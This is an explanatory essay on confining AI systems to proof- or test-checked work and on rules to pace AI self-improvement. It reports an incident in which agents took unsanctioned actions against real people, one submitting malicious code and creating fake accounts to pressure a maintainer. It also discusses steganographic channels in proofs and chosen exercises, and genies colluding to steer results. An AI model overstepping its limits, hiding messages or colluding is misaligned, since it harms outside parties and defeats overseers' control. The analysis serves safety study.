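METR's estimate uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate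 drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic's numbers were close to this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Most forecasts had been lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

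If AI has doubled the pace of progress, working backwards implies that it has helped researchers far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in the doubling. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise 4 to 9 times, the square of that. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Such self-reports have been wrong before, and a tenfold uplift is four times what Kwa inferred from the code in July.

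Two critics attribute less of the acceleration to AI. One of them, Tadepalli (2026), argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling labour alone makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both labour and research computing makes it 3 times as fast. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

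The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed because of reinforcement learning that trains models to reason, rather than because of AI agents. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training, and AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress changed in much the same way a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had earlier linked the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models as well. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but its reasons for attributing most of the present pace to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh the two explanations against each other.

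This explanation would not reassure supporters of confinement, because that kind of reinforcement learning uses checkable tasks, which a confined AI can write.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organizational investment.

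By the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, a November 2026 article in The News International. This may not conflict with the earlier statement, which concerned a long trend in measured capability, while his followed a burst of releases that autumn. But an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and the company has not published a new figure.

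Amdahl's law is one possible explanation for why AI can write most of the code at two companies but apparently speed up only one of them. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. If AI instead tripled the speed of the 90% of the work in which it did at least large chunks, the speed-up would be 1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 2.5. Moderate help with almost everything can therefore speed up work more than fully automating a quarter of it, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure either effect.

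None of these companies confined its AI to checkable work, so their results suggest an upper limit for a company that does. A confined AI working with tests and metrics would probably speed up AI progress to 1.3 to 1.8 times its previous rate if the people working with it had no more chips than before. A year of progress would then take seven to nine months. An AI confined to proofs would hardly change the date of the next model.

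## Which risks pass to the next model and which are removed

The last step of the objection is that people will use a confined AI's results to train unconfined models. Suppose a careful company lets its AI deliver only programs with a machine-checked proof, the strictest form of confinement. The company uses one of these programs to train a successor model, then sells the successor as an assistant that answers questions about health and law, where no checker can verify the answers.

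### Where the guarantee stops

The company's engineers have a slow, simple training program that they trust, and they ask the AI for a fast version that runs on thousands of chips. The specification is that both programs must produce the same final weights. The AI delivers the fast program with a proof, and the proof checker accepts it. If numbers are treated as exact, the theorem is

for every dataset D and all starting weights w₀: fast(D, w₀) = slow(D, w₀)

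The guarantee covers the whole training run, so the engineers know that the final weights are exactly those the slow program would have produced. This is useful because a bug could waste weeks of computing. But customers receive answers that the network computes from those weights, and the theorem doesn't cover those answers.

The theorem holds for every dataset, whether its answers are honest or dishonest, so nobody can extend it to cover the answers. Engineers therefore cannot use it to determine whether the model they trained is honest.

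A model with a single weight makes this concrete. The model hears one question, whether two medicines are safe to take together, and answers "no" with probability p, which the weight controls. The right answer is "no". If k of the ten training examples say "no", the loss is

L = −[k ln p + (10 − k) ln(1 − p)] / 10

and it is lowest at p = k/10. With nine correct examples, a perfect training program produces a model that is right 90% of the time. With two correct examples, the same perfect program produces a model that is right 20% of the time.

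*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a real training system that was written in Lean and has a proof of this kind, also verified in Lean. Certigrad trains models that contain random steps, so it has to estimate the gradient by sampling. The main theorem is that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true gradient of the expected loss.

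In their simplest example of what such a proof can catch, a programmer needs the slope of ln(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ) instead of eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Both formulas give 0.5 at x = 0, so a test at that point would pass. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.12 and the right one gives 0.88. When the programmer attempts a proof, Lean reduces the claim to a false equation between the two formulas. The proof fails, and the programmer can read the correct formula from the equation.

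Errors like this are hard to find by experiment. As Selsam and colleagues point out, noisy data, a badly chosen model or numerical instability can stall training in the same way, and people usually blame one of those. A proof rules out only one cause of bad behaviour. In 2017 even that assurance was incomplete, because Certigrad relied on an unverified library for its matrix arithmetic. Recent proofs about GPU kernels are starting to close this gap, but closing it completely would verify only the company's training program, not the model it produces.

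### Checking the trained network

The company could instead try to prove properties of the successor itself. Researchers have held an annual contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the task as an open problem despite years of effort.

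A typical task gives the tool a network that recognises handwritten digits, one image, and a small number ε. The tool must either prove that the network still gives the right answer when each pixel changes by up to ε, or find a change that makes the answer wrong. Testing can't settle this because a standard digit image has 784 pixels, and even with only two possible values per pixel, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

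The leading tools calculate bounds instead. If one number entering a neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. A tool carries such bounds through every layer, and if the right digit wins even in the worst case, the proof is complete. But the bounds get looser as it does this. Many neurons pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so when the bounds include both, the tool has to allow for both. It can split the problem into two cases and bound each more tightly, but 30 such neurons could require 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines better bounds with clever splitting.

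The contest's limits give some idea of how far these tools are from handling a language model. Each tool runs on one rented machine with at most one GPU, and the time limits for a whole set of tasks can total at most six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100. A company could spend far more, but a language model has billions of weights and accepts any text.

Rounding is a problem here, as it is for GPU kernels. The tools mostly treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but networks run on rounded numbers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both be right under the rules. The 2026 rules require the input to stay exactly within the limits. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a case very near the boundary can still depend on the software that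 runs the network.

Faster tools would not solve the larger problem of specification. "The advice doesn't harm the patient" lacks the precision of "the digit stays a 3". The successor in this example is a chatbot, and even Nora Ammann, who defends the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that the approach can produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

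### What the confined AI hands on

The fast training program produces the same weights for less money, so it does not affect the successor's character. The AI has the least influence on the next model's character in tasks where its work can be proven most strongly.

The AI has more influence over its successor when the company also accepts other kinds of checked work. For example, a proof checker can confirm every answer in a set of exercises the AI writes for the successor, but the AI still chooses the exercises, and that choice shapes what the successor learns. Just a few thousand examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 were enough to improve the behaviour of an early Opus 4.8, and the same method could make a model worse.

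The *Technical primer* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 makes the general point that each generation of AI shapes the next more strongly as AI does more of the work. Supporters of confinement have a way to limit this influence.

### The one-bit argument

A correct answer can carry a hidden message, a technique known as steganography. A valid proof might include a passage designed to manipulate its reader, and a program that meets its specification could encode a message in the order of its lines.

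Paul Christiano, now a well-known AI safety researcher, proposed an early defence in the 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. It imagines a genie in a bottle that wants to destroy civilisation but wants even more to be released rather than killed. A filter checks whatever the genie writes and tells the owner only whether it was a valid answer, always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing carries no message. The owner uses a new genie for every question:

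1. Is there a proof of length 1? Of length 2? And so on, until a genie finds one.
2. Is there a proof of that length that begins with 0? If not, is there one that begins with 1?
3. The owner repeats this for each later symbol until the whole proof is known.

The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, with ties broken by alphabetical order, so no genie picked it. The method takes about two questions per symbol. Christiano estimated that a cleverer version needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

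The scheme depends on every genie telling the truth. A genie that stays silent when there is a proof beginning with 0 pushes the owner towards one that begins with 1, and if many genies did this, they could steer the whole result. Commenters argued that genies might accept punishment to help one another in this way. Christiano first defended the scheme, then added a note that it "doesn't work at all".

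Ammann's version does not depend on what the AI wants. The AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its influence is at most one bit per question. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the operators can instead limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. If 2ᵏ answers would be acceptable, the choice can carry up to k bits.

This works best for theorems and for programs that must match an existing one. Even there, a program with 20 pairs of lines that could go in either order has about a million acceptable versions, so the AI's choice among them can carry 20 bits of information. A trusted formatter that always sorts such lines the same way would remove this choice.

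Training material gives the AI much more room to encode information. If it has 2,000 valid exercises and hands over 1,000, it can choose them in about 2¹⁹⁹⁴ ways, so the choice could carry nearly 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text, even though a proof checker has approved each one. The operators could take all 2,000 and draw 1,000 at random, but the AI would still have written every exercise. The argument fails almost entirely for metric-scored work, because any training script that beats the best score is acceptable and nobody can prove that only one does.

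### A correct answer that people asked for

Even a perfect one-bit limit does not help when the danger lies in the answer the operators wanted, because the limit restricts how many answers the AI can choose between, not how much difference the answer makes. Suppose they ask for the exact weights that their slow program would produce after 100 days, and the AI somehow finds them in one day. Only one answer is correct, so the AI cannot hide a message in it. The company still gets its successor 99 days early, with whatever behavior the successor learned from its training data.

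Christiano described a version of this problem in 2010. If almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity, even a cure that no genie had tampered with would probably be deadly. Running a training program, by contrast, harms nobody, and the risk depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

Ammann also requires the answer to respect a safety specification, which might be written to rule out anything that helps to build an unconfined successor. To enforce such a specification, the verifier would need a model of what the company will do with the program. Ammann regards the framework as a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over a large group, and the decision of a few executives to release a model does not average out. Operators can still refuse to ask the question, but then the protection comes from a policy about which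 tasks to allow rather than from the checker.

### Risks that move to the successor

Toner and colleagues write that automating AI research makes AI more dangerous, both because people understand and control the research less and because they have less time to respond to what it produces.

People understand less of the work because AI systems produce more of it and people have less time to read it. Researchers at the CSET workshop already found it hard to fully understand what current systems produce. A company whose staff are less involved is also less likely to notice harms early, and some attendees feared that an AI with unwanted goals could use the research process to pursue those goals.

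Confinement slows this loss, since people still choose the questions and read the results. But a checker also lets people use code without understanding it. Selsam and colleagues count it as an advantage that no human has to understand a proof to trust it. After a few years of such work, a company could own a large body of training code that meets every specification but that few of its staff could explain. This may not matter much for proof-checked code, because the specification fixes what the code does. It matters more for a training script chosen for its score, because people know that the model's loss fell but not what else changed in the model. A strict scheme makes this worse because it excludes all of the AI's plain English, including its explanations.

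The loss of time also affects everyone outside the laboratory. AISI warns that automated research could bring forward capabilities useful for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and that progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Suppose a company releases a new generation of models every twelve months and needs six months to test each one, which leaves six months to spare. On the earlier estimate for a confined AI that may use tests and metrics, the same progress would take seven to nine months, leaving one to three months to spare. If the AI is confined to proofs, almost all of the six spare months remain.

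The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that this could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of it could provoke international conflict. A confined AI is unlikely to cause an explosion by itself, but an unconfined successor could.

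The danger from the successor also depends on what it can do outside AI research. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants found it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world, as in much of biomedicine. If the second group is right, governments would have some time between the automation of research and its wider effects. The experiments on transfer from checkable tasks fit this second view slightly better, but developers rarely rely on transfer alone, since they also train their models on other kinds of work.

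### Risks that confinement removes

Confinement removes most of the danger of direct manipulation, because an AI that can deliver only proofs and code cannot talk to people to flatter, threaten or persuade them. It can still hide things in the code, but a formatter and a limit on the number of bits it outputs can reduce how much.

It also removes open-ended action, the freedom to pursue a task by any available route. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what agents from several models did with that freedom in July 2026, when the institute set them a cyber security challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software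 project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

A confined agent would have worked on the same challenge in a sealed copy and returned only its solution for a program to check. The seal protects as much as the checker does, so an agent that can reach the internet while it works is not usefully confined, however strictly the operators check its final output.

The third benefit is more secure software. Ammann points to seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, and to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that showed that formal methods could eliminate exploitable bugs. Ammann would start with critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supplies and transport. A proof that a program has no exploitable bugs helps only the defender, whereas an AI that looks for bugs is equally useful to attackers.

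This benefit can outlast the confinement. If a program meets its security specification for all inputs, it does so for inputs from an unconfined successor, no matter how capable that successor is. A confined AI that writes such programs could therefore protect people against a model it had helped to build. The protection covers only what the specification mentions, assumes that the hardware works as described, and does not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Proving that nobody can use a program to attack other systems is also much harder than proving that the program itself resists attack, because it would require a description of every system the program might touch. Owners of old software also have to replace it, ideally before the successor arrives.

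### Three baselines

Whether confinement is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. The table compares no confinement, one developer confining its present AI but not the successor, and every developer confining its present AI and all successors.

| Risk | No confinement | One developer confines its present AI | Everyone confines every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present AI manipulates people | Open | Nearly gone at that developer, open elsewhere | Nearly gone |
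| Present AI acts freely in the world | Open | Gone at that developer if the seal holds | Gone if every seal holds |
| Critical software is insecure | AI can write proofs, but also attacks | Verified replacements for anyone who installs them | The same, from stronger authors |
| People understand less of the research | Greatest | Smaller, since people keep the judgement | Smaller at first, grows with each generation |
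| People have less time to respond | Greatest | Somewhat smaller | Smaller, and the models that arrive are confined |
| Successor manipulates people or acts freely | Open, soonest | Open, a little later | Nearly gone while everyone complies |

One developer's confinement is at least as good as none in every row. The objection is right, though, that it barely improves the bottom row, which contains the strongest model.

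The comparison leaves out the developer's rivals, though. By the earlier estimates, measured at the old pace, an unconfined company might make two years of progress in the time a confined one makes a year and a half of progress. If small leads can become decisive, as GovAI fears, a cautious company that falls behind loses the lead to a less cautious one.

Confinement can also be compared with not using the AI at all. Ammann intends the framework for systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly, because they could exploit human psychology, copy themselves out of the laboratory or improve themselves. Without a confinement scheme, a company might keep such a model switched off. If the scheme persuades the company to switch it on and give it AI research to do, then the faster research and the earlier successor are drawbacks of confinement. If the company would have run the model anyway,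 confinement causes neither.

Confining every model closes the gap between the training program and the trained network, because the successor's own outputs must then pass a checker too. It would also mean giving up chatbots and most other uses of AI for advice or conversation. Every generation has to stay confined, because confinement doesn't change a model's weights, and a single decision or theft is enough to release it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems all become much more important if they can fully build their own successors.

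The scheme may also fail for sufficiently capable systems. Ammann limits it to systems that cannot discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them, presumably because a system that could might escape the box in a way its builders could not have modelled. Each round of confined research brings the next model closer to that limit. Confining every generation would give people time to find a better method, but they would have less time if the confined models were used to speed up AI research.

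## Rules meant to keep a confined AI out of AI research

A checker accepts or rejects work without information about how people will use it. Supporters of confinement could therefore add a rule to keep the AI's work out of AI research. They could accept only proofs from the AI, restrict it to an approved list of specifications, deny it chips for experiments, or have it refuse machine learning tasks. They could also limit the training of the AI's successors instead of restricting its own work further.

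### Refusing machine learning tasks

A rule against machine learning tasks would block open requests for a new optimizer, a training script or a set of exercises for the next model. Anthropic has already done something similar by limiting Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing it.

The rule runs into trouble when a request has more than one use. Suppose a company that makes medical scanners asks for a faster routine for multiplying large matrices on a common GPU. The specification is that for all matrices A and B of matching sizes, the new routine gives the same result as a slow one that everyone trusts. The company needs it because its software works out an image by repeated correction. X holds the unknown image, with one column for each slice of the body. A describes how the scanner's beams cross the body, and B holds the measurements.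 The software repeats

X ← X − η·Aᵀ(AX − B)

until the predicted measurements AX are close to B. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.)

An AI laboratory that trains the simplest kind of network layer has inputs A, weights W and correct outputs B. The layer computes AW, and if the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, gradient descent repeats

W ← W − η·Aᵀ(AW − B)

The formulas differ only in the name of the unknown. Each step takes one multiplication by A and one by Aᵀ, so both customers could send the AI the same specification and would get back the same program with the same proof.

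Some requests contain clues about what the code is for. A scanner's matrix is mostly zeros, which imaging software usually exploits, while 16-bit numbers and thousands of linked chips suggest AI training. But a customer who asks for a routine that works on any matrix gives no such clue, and has a good reason to want that routine. Imaging and AI training also overlap, since many imaging companies train neural networks to find tumours. The scanner company can also publish or sell the routine once it has it.

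The operators would therefore have to judge the customer as well as the request. Within one company this is feasible, because managers know which project an engineer is working on. With outside customers, the operators would have to check identities and screen requests automatically, and many refusals would be mistaken. If 100 of 10,000 requests for numerical code were for AI research, a filter that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would refuse 585 requests, of which 495 (85%) would have nothing to do with AI research. Filters for cybersecurity, which also has both good and bad uses, already have this problem. Anthropic accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that its filters will keep blocking some harmless requests, because it wanted a wide safety margin.

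For a leading AI company, whose models now write most of its code, the rule would also mean giving up most of that help.

### Accepting only proofs

If the operators accept only proof-checked work, the checker enforces the rule and they don't have to guess a customer's motives. The rule blocks training scripts, small test runs and anything else judged by a score. It still allows the matrix routine, other kernels that make training somewhat cheaper, and theorems that a developer can turn into exercises.

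The rule is also less strict than it appears, because the result of an experiment can be written as a theorem. If an engineer fixes the data, the random starting weights and the rules for rounding, a training run always ends with the same loss. "This script ends with a loss below 2.28" is then a precise mathematical statement, and a proof checker could confirm it by working through the arithmetic. Today that would be far too slow for anything but a toy network. Cryptographers can produce short proofs that a long computation was done correctly, but producing them still takes a lot of computation. If it comes to take much less, a rule that allows any theorem would also allow measured experiments.

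The rule would exclude most ordinary software, because nobody has an exact specification for it. It would also exclude useful safety research, such as the work in which agents relied on scores throughout to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models.

### An approved list of specifications

Operators could exclude theorems about experiments by limiting the AI to specifications approved one at a time. A standards body or regulator might list specifications for operating-system kernels, encryption and power-grid control software. Experts would judge each specification once, publicly and in advance, instead of judging every customer.

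A specification can be narrow enough to rule out other uses. ML-KEM, a US encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, also multiplies matrices, but their entries are built from whole numbers between 0 and 3,328, and results wrap around like the hours on a clock. A fast routine for that arithmetic is little help in training neural networks, which need fractions. The experts would have to review the scanner company's general routine. They could still approve it, but they would know that it also helps AI developers.

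A verified firewall is one example of what might go on the list. David Dalrymple, lead author on the "guaranteed safe AI" framework, proposed it while directing the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research agency, in its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The firewall would protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

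Dalrymple also described how such work would help train stronger models. ARIA plans to release its verification tools openly, and Dalrymple expected frontier companies to value tasks such as verifying a firewall for training their next models. A trusted proof checker would give those models feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Dalrymple called this a win-win, because models that are better at proving things would make the tools more valuable. This is a problem for anyone worried about successor models, because even work unrelated to machine learning can help train them.

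Keeping the proofs secret would not prevent this. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's current plan, mentions certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive details. But a developer can make a training exercise with only the specification and a checker, because the model in training writes its own attempts. Users have to see the specification to know what the software guarantees.

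The list would take a lot of expert work. Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. The list would also exclude most new mathematics and algorithms, including some unrelated to AI.

### No chips for experiments

Operators could give the AI enough chips to run on but none for training other models. The data centre's staff could enforce this limit by logging every job, which is easier than judging a customer's purpose. The limit would stop the propose-and-score loop from running on its own.

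A limit on computing time would have to be very tight to keep the AI out of AI research, because useful experiments can be tiny. The fastest nanoGPT speedrun takes 1.43 minutes on eight GPUs, or 0.19 GPU-hours, so a single GPU provides enough computing time in a day for about 125 such runs. A looser limit would still stop the AI from confirming its results on large models, which accounts for most of the cost.

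The larger gap is that a person can copy the AI's training script to another machine and run it. If the operators allow that, the rule adds a few minutes of human work to each experiment. If they forbid it, someone has to recognise training scripts, which brings back the problem of judging requests. People could also time the AI's kernels for it, which would slow its work on faster equivalent programs but not stop it. The rule would also stop safety experiments unless the operators exempted them.

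In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask companies to track computing power, among other things. They expect a company to use more of its chips to run its own models as AI takes over research. Companies still need systems to classify what each computing job is for.

### Limiting the training of successors

All these rules are meant to keep harmless-looking work from reaching a developer who will misuse it. A limit on training successors instead applies to the developer directly. The confined AI could write a matrix routine for anyone, without anyone having to decide whether it was for hospitals. Regulators would watch the few companies able to train frontier models, where the new danger arises.

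Whoever sets these rules would need to know when a model has become good enough at AI research for them to be necessary. The leading AI companies have thresholds for this in their safety policies.

| Company | What the threshold describes | Latest judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Mythos 5.2, November 2026: not reached |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: reached |
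| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, for example a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | GPT-6.2 Astra: not reached |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate | October 2026: no significant speed-up found |

The OpenAI definitions come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind definition comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost.

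Anthropic's judgement is the most disputed. Anthropic updated the threshold for automated AI research in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

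Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it either. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had estimated only days earlier that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. METR's range extends well to either side of a doubling, so nobody can say with confidence whether the speed has doubled. The decision therefore rests on the judgement of Anthropic, which would also have to act on it.

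EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its strongest model High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. OpenAI still released Astra the same month. Under the April 2025 framework, a High rating calls for stronger security, but only a Critical rating requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out suitable safeguards. The framework does not stop a company from using a High-rated model to build the next one.

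OpenAI and Anthropic also each track a single capability score over time. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Anthropic's is called AECI. Such an index can show whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, but not why.

### Measuring what happens inside a company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would give outsiders more information about AI research. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Several of the measures would help a regulator who wanted to limit AI's role in building its successors.

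| Measure | What it would reveal | What companies still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI takes part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases | Decide which decisions count and survey staff |
| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend overseeing AI | Track time without invading privacy |
| Share of spending that goes on computing | Whether chips are replacing staff | Calculate and report it |
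| AI permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Collect the lists from every team and keep them current |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Define an incident and build ways to detect it |
| Defects in AI-written work | How often mistakes get past human review | Tag the work and trace its faults |

No single metric is enough. Chan and colleagues would be much more concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and defects in its work also increased than if only one of these happened. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and that companies also compare how fast AI automates safety research and capability research. Safety research may lag because safety is harder to measure.

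A regulator could use these measures to tell that AI was doing more of the research, but not whether a particular kernel or set of exercises had come from a confined AI. A limit on successors doesn't require that information.

### Waiting periods

The most specific proposal for such a limit came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Companies could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Parekh's commentary on the plan, *AI* (2026), adds that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases,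 and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors work inside banks.

Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, companies have for years used AI to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, an AI builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. The fast matrix routine is at the harmless end, but it would also let a company train a larger model for the same money. A law would have to state whether engineers may use the new model for such work during the wait, and a proof that the routine is correct would not help answer that question.

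Anthropic has adopted a shorter-term version of this restriction for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, so Anthropic could use the model during those two weeks to work on the kind of verified software that an approved list would contain.

The delay to the successor is shorter than the wait, because the company's older models keep doing AI research in the meantime. If a new model would make research 1.4 times as fast, then during a 75-day wait the company does work that would have taken 54 days with the new model (75/1.4), so the wait delays the successor by 21 days. A 14-day wait delays it by only four. If the new model would have doubled the speed, the delays are 38 days and seven days. The same wait therefore causes a longer delay when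 the jump in capability is larger.

Häggström (2026), in the sharply critical *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would delay AI's escape from human control by only 84 days, even assuming that research stops completely during each wait and that the escape comes after six more generations. If older models kept working during the waits and each generation brought a 1.4-fold gain, the delay would be about 24 days. Häggström thinks a company on course for disaster should delay it whatever its rivals do. Amodei, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), defends the short wait as enough to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That gives people some time to examine the model before it influences its successor, which matters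 even if the wait hardly delays AI development.

The wording leaves room for evasion, because a company that improved its models in small steps might never have one with "significantly greater" capabilities than the last and so never have to wait.

### Broader calls to set the pace

Employees of the leading companies had asked for something less specific in July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures by the time Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated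 research*).

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a stated level of capability within a given jurisdiction. The group suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although its earlier plan put international agreement first.

ControlAI, a campaign group, would go much further and ban AIs that improve other AIs. Read literally, the ban would cover the AI that chose better tile sizes for Gemini's training kernel, as well as the AI-written exercises that developers now use by the hundred thousand. Its general aim is clear, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as improving an AI, since the matrix routine, for example, doesn't improve any AI until somebody trains one with it.

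### Whether a cautious company can compete

Each of these rules requires the company that accepts it to give something up, and rivals may not accept it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, makes a related objection to confinement itself in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues that ordinary software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for them and someone has to deal with the risks.

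Tegmark conjectures in reply that more intelligent networks can convert more of what they know into ordinary code. AI-written kernels and schedulers already outperform those written by experts, so confined AI can compete where a specification exists. But no one has written a verified program that holds a conversation or recognises a tumour as well as a neural network does, so for now Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument.

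Another reply is that a method only has to be competitive if rivals are free to use a better one. If a law confined every company's models, or made every company wait, no company would lose its lead by being cautious. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with safety research and the ability to judge risk. Safety research takes time, so developers need a way to hold back until it catches up.

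The difficulty is getting everyone to agree. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that a slowdown was "literally impossible", and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one. In September, though, Musk was among the technology leaders who quickly endorsed Amodei's first call to slow down, according to Parekh, although endorsing it did not commit them to slowing down. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

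Anthropic's own behaviour supports both sides. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is a significant sacrifice when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it adopted a 14-day wait instead of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and The Straits Times attributes the difference partly to pressure from investors. Investors did not react badly to the shorter wait, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

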